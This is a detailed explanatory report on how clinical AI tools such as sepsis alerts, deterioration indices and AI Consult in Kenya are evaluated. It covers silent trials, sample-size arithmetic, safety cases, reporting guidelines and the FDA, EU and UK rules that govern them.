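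In the 2025 study, AI Consult had little effect on treatment errors until Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. Two features of the later trial would make the tool look less useful. The trial added no incentives to use it, and it began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may recently have used AI Consult and kept habits they learned from it.

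The trial recorded six deaths, and its reviewers judged that AI Consult caused none of them. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, too few to show either benefit or harm.

Some patients have probably benefited. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and says AI Consult prompted her to refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. But the trial suggests that such cases were too rare to change the overall results much, or that clinicians in the control group often made equally good decisions.

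### Rapid-response calls at 11 hospitals

Many hospitals evaluate alerts without random assignment. In 2026, Nahass and colleagues reported in NEJM AI on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The hospitals had set up the Epic Deterioration Index to automatically call a rapid-response team, which brings staff with intensive-care skills to a patient on an ordinary ward.

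In-hospital mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, appropriately describes this as an association, since the study compared two periods.

The death rate could also have fallen because the hospitals hired more nurses, adopted better treatments, or moved more dying patients to hospices. If two in every 100 high-risk patients died in a hospice instead of on a ward, their hospital death rate would drop by two percentage points without anyone living longer.

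The type of patient counted as high-risk could also have changed. For example, if nurses began to record vital signs more often, the index might flag an additional 25 less ill patients for every 100 it would have flagged before. If one of those 25 died, the death rate among flagged patients would drop from 23.1% to 19.3% without any change in who survived.

The size of the fall in deaths is another reason for caution. For every 100 stays, about 12 more had a rapid-response call and 4.5 fewer ended in death. If the additional calls alone explained the difference, more than one in three of them would have saved a life, which seems too high. Some patients who would have had a call anyway may have had it sooner, which would make the alerts' effect more plausible, but other changes probably explain part of the fall.

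A staggered rollout gives better evidence because it compares hospitals over the same period. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied such a rollout at 19 American hospitals, where nurses working remotely reviewed an AI model's hourly scores and contacted the wards. Among patients whose scores triggered an alert, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower than at hospitals that didn't yet have the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). A general improvement in treatment would have affected both groups, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

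Adams and colleagues (2022) compared 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals according to whether a clinician had confirmed the system's alert. Taj and colleagues list it among the studies that reported fewer deaths. But every patient had an alert, so the study compared clinicians' responses rather than care with and without AI. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with obvious sepsis, or on quieter wards where patients got better care anyway.

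In both New Jersey and Escobar's hospitals, any benefit came from the alert and the people who responded to it together, so a hospital that bought the index but had no team to send shouldn't expect the same results. These studies also don't show that AI was necessary. A simple score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure might have done as well if it had also called the team automatically.

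### From alert to treatment

An alert prevents a death only if all of the following happen:

1. The system flags a patient who is getting worse.
2. The staff haven't already recognised the problem.
3. Someone sees the alert and gives the right treatment because of it.
4. The earlier treatment saves a patient who would otherwise have died.

The expected number of deaths avoided is:

Deaths avoided = N × s × u × r × b

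Here N is the number of patients who deteriorate, s is the share of them the system flags, u is the share of flagged patients whose deterioration staff hadn't recognised, r is the share of these unrecognised patients who get prompt treatment because of the alert, and b is how much that treatment lowers their risk of death. The table compares two invented systems, each in a hospital where 1,000 patients deteriorate.

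| | Mediocre predictor, strong response | Good predictor, weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (s) | 50% | 90% |
| Not already recognised (u) | 40% | 10% |
| Treated promptly because of the alert (r) | 80% | 30% |
| Reduction in risk of death (b) | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Deaths avoided | 16 | about 3 |

The better predictor flags almost twice as many of these patients but saves fewer lives. Most of its alerts concern patients whose doctors are already treating them, as happened with the first Epic Sepsis Model, and staff ignore most of the rest. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 100% would save less than one additional life, while getting staff to act on 80% of its useful alerts instead of 30% would save about five.

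Accuracy still matters, because false alarms can cause alert fatigue and lead to harmful treatment. If the mediocre system raised 5,000 false alarms, and each led to unnecessary treatment that killed one patient in 1,000, the system would cause five deaths while preventing 16.

The same steps help explain why the Kenyan trial found no clear benefit. Clinicians often didn't fully follow sound advice, and most patients would probably have recovered anyway.

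A correct alert can fail to reach the clinician, as may have happened in one of the two deaths that Penda investigated during the 2025 study. An infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them. Red alerts didn't always appear on the screen at that early stage of the rollout.

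### Care without AI also kills patients

The other death was in the group without AI. A young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult flagged the need for a closer examination, but it was running silently, so the clinician couldn't see the warnings. Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen the alerts and acted on them. That is uncertain, but a death because a warning was unavailable matters as much as one caused by a wrong warning.

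Any system should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. In MASAI, two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. At Penda, reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of people who die from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries had already reached the health system. Many of them presumably died because of a missed diagnosis or poor treatment.

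High error rates in ordinary care leave room for AI to help, but they don't show that a particular system will. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might do more good at clinics with lower standards than Penda's, which already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. But those clinics may lack the tests, drugs or specialists needed to follow its advice, so even a correct warning might not change the patient's outcome.

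## What evidence would justify relying on a system?

The evidence a hospital needs depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anyone would catch it. For software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, good accuracy on local patients may be enough, because the radiologist still reads every scan. For software that recommends drug doses in intensive care, a hospital should want a trial in which patients did at least as well with it as without it.

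### The stages of evidence

Researchers usually test a system on old records first and on real care last.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out data, which developers kept out of training | Whether the model works on new patients from the same source | Whether it works elsewhere or in later years |
| External validation | Accuracy at another place or time | Accuracy at the next hospital, or whether acting on the predictions is safe |
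| Stress test with altered or missing data | How the model fails | How often real patients will trigger the failure |
| Silent trial | Accuracy and number of alerts on live local data | How staff will respond |
| Study with clinicians using the system | Whether staff understand the advice and act on it sensibly | Whether patients do better, unless the study is large |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether using the system helps on average | Very rare harms, or the effect of a later version |
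| Monitoring in use | Whether accuracy or outcomes have changed | Whether the system caused the change |

A model can do well on held-out data and fail completely on live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial of 523 kidneys. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

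The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more of their blockages on the right side. Giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84. After retraining, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. The clinicians never saw the bad predictions, so the original failure didn't affect any infant's care.

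A silent trial is useful only if researchers check the predictions against what happened to the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against clinical findings on site. Silent trials have no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney study, wants hospitals to be required to run silent trials before adopting AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

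Silent trials can also measure how often inputs are missing or late, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends. Old records often don't show delays, because every result has arrived by the time researchers use them.

Some problems appear only when staff use the system. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software for diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on past images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

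Once a system is in use, Fosset and colleagues recommend monitoring both its accuracy and patients' outcomes, because one can change without the other. An alert may stay accurate while nurses gradually stop responding to it. Its accuracy may also fall without harming patients, because doctors had already learned to ignore its weaker predictions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals actually monitor, adapt and retire models.

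### Ruling out rare fatal errors

Suppose a hospital uses a system on n patients and finds no fatal errors. If the true risk of a fatal error is p per patient, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 patients with no fatal errors, the true rate of fatal errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 patients with known outcomes and no fatal errors. If one fatal error occurs, it needs about 47,000 patients, and if two occur, about 63,000.

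These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every fatal error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports seeing none. If reviewers recognise only half of all fatal errors, a hospital that finds none needs about 60,000 patients instead of 30,000 to draw the same conclusion.

The choice of patients to count matters even more. A sepsis alert can miss sepsis only in patients who have it. If 4% of the 30,000 patients had sepsis, only 1,200 tested the system for that error, and the upper bound on the miss rate among patients with sepsis is 1 in 400. The same applies to any subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drugs. If 3,000 of the patients were over 80, the bound for that age group is 1 in 1,000.

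### How large a trial has to be

A randomised trial compares death rates, so nobody has to decide whether the system caused a particular death. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the system. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

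| Deaths without the system | Deaths with the system | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | about 28,000 |
| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| 20% | 18% | about 6,000 |
| 23% | 16% | about 500 |

The first and third rows both assume a 10% relative fall in deaths, but the trial of high-risk patients needs less than a quarter as many people. The last row uses the death rates of high-risk patients in the Taiwanese ECG trial. An effect as large as the one in those patients is unusual, so researchers who plan for it will often run a trial that is too small.

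Even the largest of these trials couldn't rule out rare fatal errors. A system that killed one patient in 10,000 would cause about three deaths among 28,000 patients, too few to notice among the roughly 1,260 deaths expected in that group. The trial could still show that the system saved more patients than it killed.

### Why an update or a new hospital weakens the evidence

All of this evidence applies to a particular version of the software, used by particular staff on particular patients. A hospital that uses a system on 50 patients a day needs 600 days to reach 30,000. If the supplier updates the software every month, those patients will be spread across about 20 versions, with about 1,500 patients each. If a version causes no fatal errors in 1,500 patients, the hospital can only rule out a fatal error rate above 1 in 500 for that version. It can combine results from different versions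 only if it has reason to think they are equally safe.

Evidence gathered before a small update may still be useful. A hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past records and find the patients for whom the output changed. If it changed for 600 out of 30,000, doctors can review those 600 and concentrate on new errors. This works best for a risk score with fixed inputs. A language model may word every answer differently, so someone has to judge which changes matter.

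The comparison also can't show how staff will respond to a new display or more alerts. Both the patients and the staff's response may be different at a new hospital, so the hospital should at least repeat the silent trial.

Fosset and colleagues illustrate a safe update with a hypothetical sepsis model that becomes poorly calibrated for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off alerts for that group and finds that a change in working practices has altered when the model receives its inputs. Engineers recalibrate the model, run it silently for seven days, then turn the alerts back on.

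Seven days is enough to check that the software runs and doesn't produce too many alerts, but not to check its sensitivity. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would see about five in that week, and not all of them would be in older patients. Turning off the alerts would also end any benefit they were still giving those patients.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the hazards, traces what could cause each one, describes the controls that should prevent it, and gives evidence that each control works. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) notes that Britain's defence, nuclear and rail industries have to produce safety cases, and that National Health Service (NHS) standards require them for health software.

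One of the most detailed published examples is the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It learned from past records which doses tended to be followed by survival. Its developers wrote in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. As a safeguard, they had already limited it to doses that doctors used fairly often.

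In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards with the help of clinical experts. They counted how often each hazard could have arisen in the MIMIC-III intensive-care records and how often the treating doctors had made the unsafe choice.

| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Doctors' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
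| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure, with the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, but no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, with the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Across the 984,269 decisions in the data, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Retraining it with a penalty for each unsafe choice reduced its total to 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made.

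That doesn't prove the system is safer than doctors. Some of the doctors' choices were probably deliberate, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or keeping it high after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. The 18,929 remaining unsafe recommendations matter more for a safety case because they show that the penalty isn't enough by itself. A hospital would also need something like a fixed rule that blocks these doses unless a doctor gives a reason.

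Festor and colleagues also used the records to estimate how patients would fare if doctors followed the system, and the system scored far above the doctors' own decisions. Such estimates are fragile because they rely heavily on patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have recommended. If a doctor and the system agree on half of all decisions, they will agree on ten in a row for only about one patient in 1,000. The researchers describe their safety work as necessary but not sufficient, and they didn't test the system in live care.

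A safety case can also cover only the hazards that people thought of. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that electronic records miss some of the fluid a patient loses. A system that misjudges the patient's fluid balance could recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly overloaded with it, and analysing the records alone would not reveal the mistake.

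### A worked safety case for late laboratory results

Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis alert on its wards, where laboratory results often arrive late. The main hazard is that a patient with sepsis gets no alert because their results are pending, and staff, reassured by the lack of an alert, start antibiotics too late.

| Cause | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| The software fills the gap with a normal value | The screen shows "results pending" instead of a low score | Tests with delayed results before every software release |
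| The score is too low without the results | A fixed rule alerts staff to dangerous vital signs | A test on past cases, then a silent trial |
| A nurse takes the lack of an alert as reassurance | The "results pending" message prompts the usual sepsis checks | A simulation in which nurses care for patients with incomplete scores |
| The laboratory becomes slower | Staff review the alert if delays exceed the range they tested | Monthly figures on delays |

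A test on past cases has to give the model each result only from the time it reached the record. If a nurse took blood at 2 am and the result arrived at 4 am, a test that makes the result available at 2 am gives it to the model two hours earlier than in real use.

Suppose these tests cover 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 300 had late results. The alert catches 80% of patients with complete results but only 50% of those with late results, so it misses 150 of the 300. If the vital-sign rule catches 60 of them, 90 remain. If the message prompts nurses to find half of those 90 in time, 45 are still missed.

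The last step may be too optimistic. The 90 patients whom the vital-sign rule missed are likely to look fairly well, so nurses may find a fifth of them instead of half. That would leave 72 undetected. The hospital should measure the controls together, because multiplying their separate success rates assumes that their failures are unrelated.

The hospital then has to argue in its safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. It should set a limit on that risk before it sees the results, and compare the results with those for patients treated without the alert. It also needs to treat false alarms as a second hazard, since the vital-sign rule will add some.

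Later examples cover parts of this process. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes a simulated safety case for a sepsis warning system. An analysis of the model's inputs found that it gave a lot of weight to age and white cell count but little to lactate and breathing rate. The researchers recorded this as a hazard because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The warning was reasonable, but the next step should be to test whether the model does miss them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team ran a chest X-ray reader silently and used the results to prepare its safety case.

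### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Hospitals can judge published evidence only if researchers describe what they did. Four guidelines cover most of the stages.

| Guideline | Used for | Main requirements | On missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Papers that develop or validate a prediction model | Describe the data, how researchers prepared them, and the model's accuracy and calibration | Say how researchers handled gaps, and how users should |
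| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality of a prediction model study | Look for bias in the choice of patients, inputs, outcomes and analysis | Judge whether the handling of gaps was appropriate |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small, early studies in clinical settings | Describe how the system fits into care, how clinicians use it and any updates | Say how the system handled missing or poor inputs |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of randomised trials | Give the software version, how its output affected decisions, and any analysis of errors | Say how researchers identified and handled missing or poor inputs |

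Of the four, only PROBAST+AI is used to assess whether a study was done well. A paper can satisfy the other three by clearly describing a bad study or a harmful system.

Papers on prediction models have followed reporting guidelines poorly. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* examined 152 papers from 2018 and 2019, and the median paper met 38.7% of the items in the original TRIPOD guideline. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a review, found that machine-learning papers met 28% of TRIPOD+AI items on average, while papers on conventional models met 38% of the original TRIPOD items. The review used a different checklist for each group, so the gap doesn't prove that machine-learning researchers report less.

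More recent work in one small field did better overall but not on missing data. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reviewed 28 cancer studies, which met an average of 60% of TRIPOD+AI items. They met an average of 23% of the items about using the model in practice, such as how to handle poor-quality data.

Reports of randomised trials are more complete. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that the median report among 65 trials met 90% of CONSORT-AI items, although reports often omitted the software version.

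Reports of generative AI trials have larger gaps. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports, nearly all about language models. Only 17 gave full details of the AI version used. How researchers handled missing or poor-quality inputs was relevant to 72 reports, and none described it fully.

That zero is partly due to strict scoring, because a report had to answer every relevant question, up to eight in all, to get credit. The guideline was also written for systems with fixed inputs, which chatbots don't have. But users leave out important facts, so trials should report the results when this happens.

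### Are randomised trials too slow?

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI. Their best argument is that a trial usually takes a year or more, by which time the supplier may have replaced the software. Medicine can also change during the trial. When international experts redefined sepsis in 2016, for example, models trained on the old definition were then predicting the wrong thing. The results of a trial that spanned the change would have been hard to interpret. And because results depend on local patients and staff, even a successful trial may be weak evidence that the system will work at another hospital.

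The best counterargument is that every quicker kind of evidence can look good when patients don't benefit. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* argues that observational data can't definitively show that a model is useful in practice. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* reports that almost half of the trials in two systematic reviews found no improvement in patients' outcomes, despite promising accuracy. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the better treatment plans could easily have been mistaken for better health without a control group.

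The argument that AI systems change too quickly for trials is weaker for risk scores than for language models. Many healthcare organisations were still using the first Epic Sepsis Model four years after the Michigan study, so there was plenty of time for a trial. By contrast, the Kenyan trial tested a tool that ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results appeared.

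Large trials can also be faster than they used to be. The Boston health system that retrained Epic's revised model has about 50,000 encounters a month, so it could fill two groups of 28,000 in under six weeks. Planning, approval and follow-up would take longer, and the trial would probably need to be larger because the death rate among all those patients would probably be below 5%. A small hospital couldn't do this alone.

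The two sides partly agree, because Fosset and colleagues still want a trial before a hospital uses a new or high-risk model. They would let a low-risk model that has done well in external validation go into monitored use without one. Suppliers have a reason to describe their products as low-risk, so somebody independent should classify the risk.

One proposal for testing models that change often is an adaptive platform trial, in which researchers can add a new version as an extra group and drop an old one. If a version seems to harm older patients, for instance, researchers can stop using it for those patients while the rest of the trial continues.

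A platform trial still needs many patients. If 12 monthly versions share a trial with 28,000 patients per group, each version has about 2,400 per group. That is enough to detect a fall in deaths from 5% to about 3.4%, but not to 4.5%. The full trial can test whether patients benefit from a system that is regularly updated, which may be what a hospital most needs to know. However, the average result could be good even if one version was harmful.

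Randomised rollout is a cheaper alternative to a conventional randomised trial. Few hospitals can introduce a system on every ward at once, so they can choose the order at random and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. The waiting wards serve as a control group, and no ward is permanently denied the system.

Randomising wards instead of patients makes the trial less efficient, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. The required number of patients rises by a factor of about:

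1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a ward. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of just 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients. Researchers must also account for changes over time, since wards with the system are observed later, on average, than wards without it.

Once the last ward has the system, the hospital has no comparison group left. It could create a new one at each major update by randomly choosing which wards get the new version first.

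## What do regulators and hospitals require?

Few regulators require proof that patients do better with a clinical AI system than without it. Device rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain mainly require manufacturers to show that a product works as claimed, at an acceptable risk. They largely leave hospitals to find out whether the product works on their own patients and whether staff respond to it sensibly.

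### How AI devices get FDA clearance

In the United States, a company can usually sell a new medical device if it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Reuters reports that FDA rules don't require most AI devices to be tested on patients, whereas new drugs need clinical trials. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI.

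Many companies do some clinical testing anyway. The recall rates in Ren and colleagues' paper imply that nearly 60% of the 903 AI devices it covered had a clinical performance study. But such a study may only have involved running the software on stored scans, which provides much weaker evidence than a trial.

This kind of review can catch a device that is inaccurate on its test patients. It is less likely to catch one relying on a shortcut that works at every test hospital, and it won't show whether nurses ignore its alerts.

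Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers make planned updates without a new application if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. For example, a company might plan to retrain a risk score every year and release the new version only if sensitivity and calibration stay above agreed limits on a fixed set of patients. This test should catch an update that makes the model less accurate on those patients, but would probably miss one that changes how doctors use it.

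FDA oversight depends on having people who can review the evidence. According to Reuters, the FDA unit that specialised in testing medical AI had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, then lost about 15 to layoffs and departures. Its scientists tried to "break" companies' models by testing them in varied clinical situations, and checked whether performance deteriorated over time. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers.

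The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting. No published figures show that the cuts have let unsafe devices through. But the lost staff did the kind of testing most likely to find failures that a company's own accuracy figures don't show.

### Which decision support is exempt?

Some clinical decision support isn't legally a medical device at all, so its supplier needs no FDA clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions in the law, all of which the software has to meet:

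1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

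Software that reads medical images fails the first condition. Sepsis alerts fail the third and fourth, because they give a specific diagnostic output and leave clinicians too little time to review it. The FDA also treats software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration as a device.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on clinical decision support software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It had previously objected to such software, but now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

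The FDA's examples show how narrow the dividing line can be.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA does |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |
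| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

Urgency is a reasonable basis for these distinctions, since a doctor with a week to decide can check more than one with five minutes. But errors in less urgent decisions can also be dangerous. A score that wrongly rates a patient's long-term heart risk as low could lead them to miss years of preventive treatment, and the FDA would not have checked the score's accuracy.

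The new leniency also covers software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but someone has to judge whether they are. In ClinDet-Bench, language models often treated missing results as normal. A model that makes this mistake may present one diagnosis because it has overlooked the others.

The FDA recommends that exempt software show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. In one of its examples, software that tracks how far patients with lung disease walk has to disclose how many days of step counts are missing. Such a disclosure would reveal a missing lactate result, but not a vaccination that a pharmacy gave and the hospital never recorded. The recommendation isn't binding, and suppliers can use another approach if it still lets clinicians review the basis for the software's advice.

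The exemption therefore relies heavily on clinicians noticing errors. The FDA warns of automation bias in its own guidance, and the experiments described earlier suggest that giving clinicians a chance to review advice isn't enough to ensure they catch its errors.

The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comments. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. A day after issuing the revision, the agency withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

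### Where chatbots fall

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on how its maker intends it to be used. A general chatbot sold for writing, coding and answering questions doesn't become a device just because a doctor asks it about a patient. The FDA therefore wouldn't check it for errors before doctors use it.

A language model marketed to doctors for clinical advice would be exempt only if it met all four conditions. It would fail the first if it read X-rays. The fourth is harder to judge, because a supplier can show the articles behind an answer but may not be able to explain why the model chose one treatment over another. Citations also don't help a doctor notice a step that the answer left out, and such omissions were the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM benchmark.

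The exemption doesn't cover advice for patients. The FDA regards software that recommends treatments to patients or their carers as a device, though its other policies leave some low-risk products unregulated. The boundaries for generative AI may still change, since the agency asked in an August 2026 discussion paper how it should regulate such products.

### The end of model cards in American records

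A 2023 federal rule separately required suppliers of certified electronic record software to tell users how a built-in predictive tool should be used, what its known risks were and how the supplier maintained it, according to Healthcare Dive. These disclosures became known as model cards. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, so the rule covered many risk scores that the FDA had never reviewed.

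The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the government's certification programme, has now abolished the requirement in a final rule published on 28 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the disclosure requirements for decision support, along with suppliers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

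ONC dropped many of its other plans, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. The American Hospital Association had also asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

A model card could have shown a hospital that a supplier had defined sepsis by billing codes, or had developed a model on patients very different from its own, although the card doesn't test anything and a busy hospital might never read it. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that suppliers may also have duties under FDA rules and discrimination law. A large hospital group can probably insist on disclosure more easily than a small rural hospital.

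### Two sets of rules in the European Union

Most diagnostic software sold in the European Union must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer prepares a clinical evaluation, and an independent organisation called a notified body checks it. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is normally high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so only some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may avoid this classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

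The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's extra requirements for medical devices until 2 August 2028. This is a one-year delay, since the Act originally set August 2027 for AI in regulated products, although the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, an industry association, describes it as two years.

Manufacturers lobbied for a single set of rules under device law, and the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly. The final Omnibus moved machinery there but not medical devices. The European Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices in a separate bill in December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

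The Omnibus may still reduce the overlap between the AI Act and device law. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only makes a device more convenient or efficient is less likely to count as high-risk.

Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption could matter to patients because it gives a company with an ageing chest X-ray reader a reason to postpone a major improvement. Device law would still apply to the reader, but the AI Act's checks on bias and robustness wouldn't.

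There may also be too few organisations to do the checking. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the limited number of notified bodies competent in both sets of rules is a bottleneck. The Omnibus lets existing device bodies assess AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the requirements begin, so more bodies will need full designation by then.

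Once the European Union's rules apply, they should catch poor training data and missing instructions better than American clearance does. The EU also now allows hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which makes it easier to check whether a model misses disease in particular groups. But it doesn't require hospitals to check, and tests done before sale can't show how a system will perform after a hospital changes which patients it tests or how often.

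### Britain's device rules and NHS standards

Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and were written for a market with little diagnostic software. As of 2025, they let manufacturers certify many diagnostic software products themselves. Since June 2025, tighter monitoring rules have required manufacturers to track devices in use and report serious incidents. These rules should help with visible failures, but probably not with missed warnings.

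Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for healthcare AI, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission's remit includes how to oversee systems that change after they go on sale and how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians.

NHS clinical-safety standards apply to health software even if it isn't a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the product. Both standards require a hazard log, a safety case and oversight by a suitably trained clinician.

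The second standard is particularly useful because it makes the hospital consider conditions on its own wards. A sepsis alert that is safe where laboratory results arrive in an hour might be unsafe where they take six. But neither standard sets a minimum accuracy or requires a trial.

### What hospitals check for themselves

Many American hospitals send proposed AI tools to a committee of clinicians, data specialists, lawyers and managers. The committee typically asks what the tool is for, what evidence supports it, whether it works on local patients, who will respond to its output and who can switch it off.

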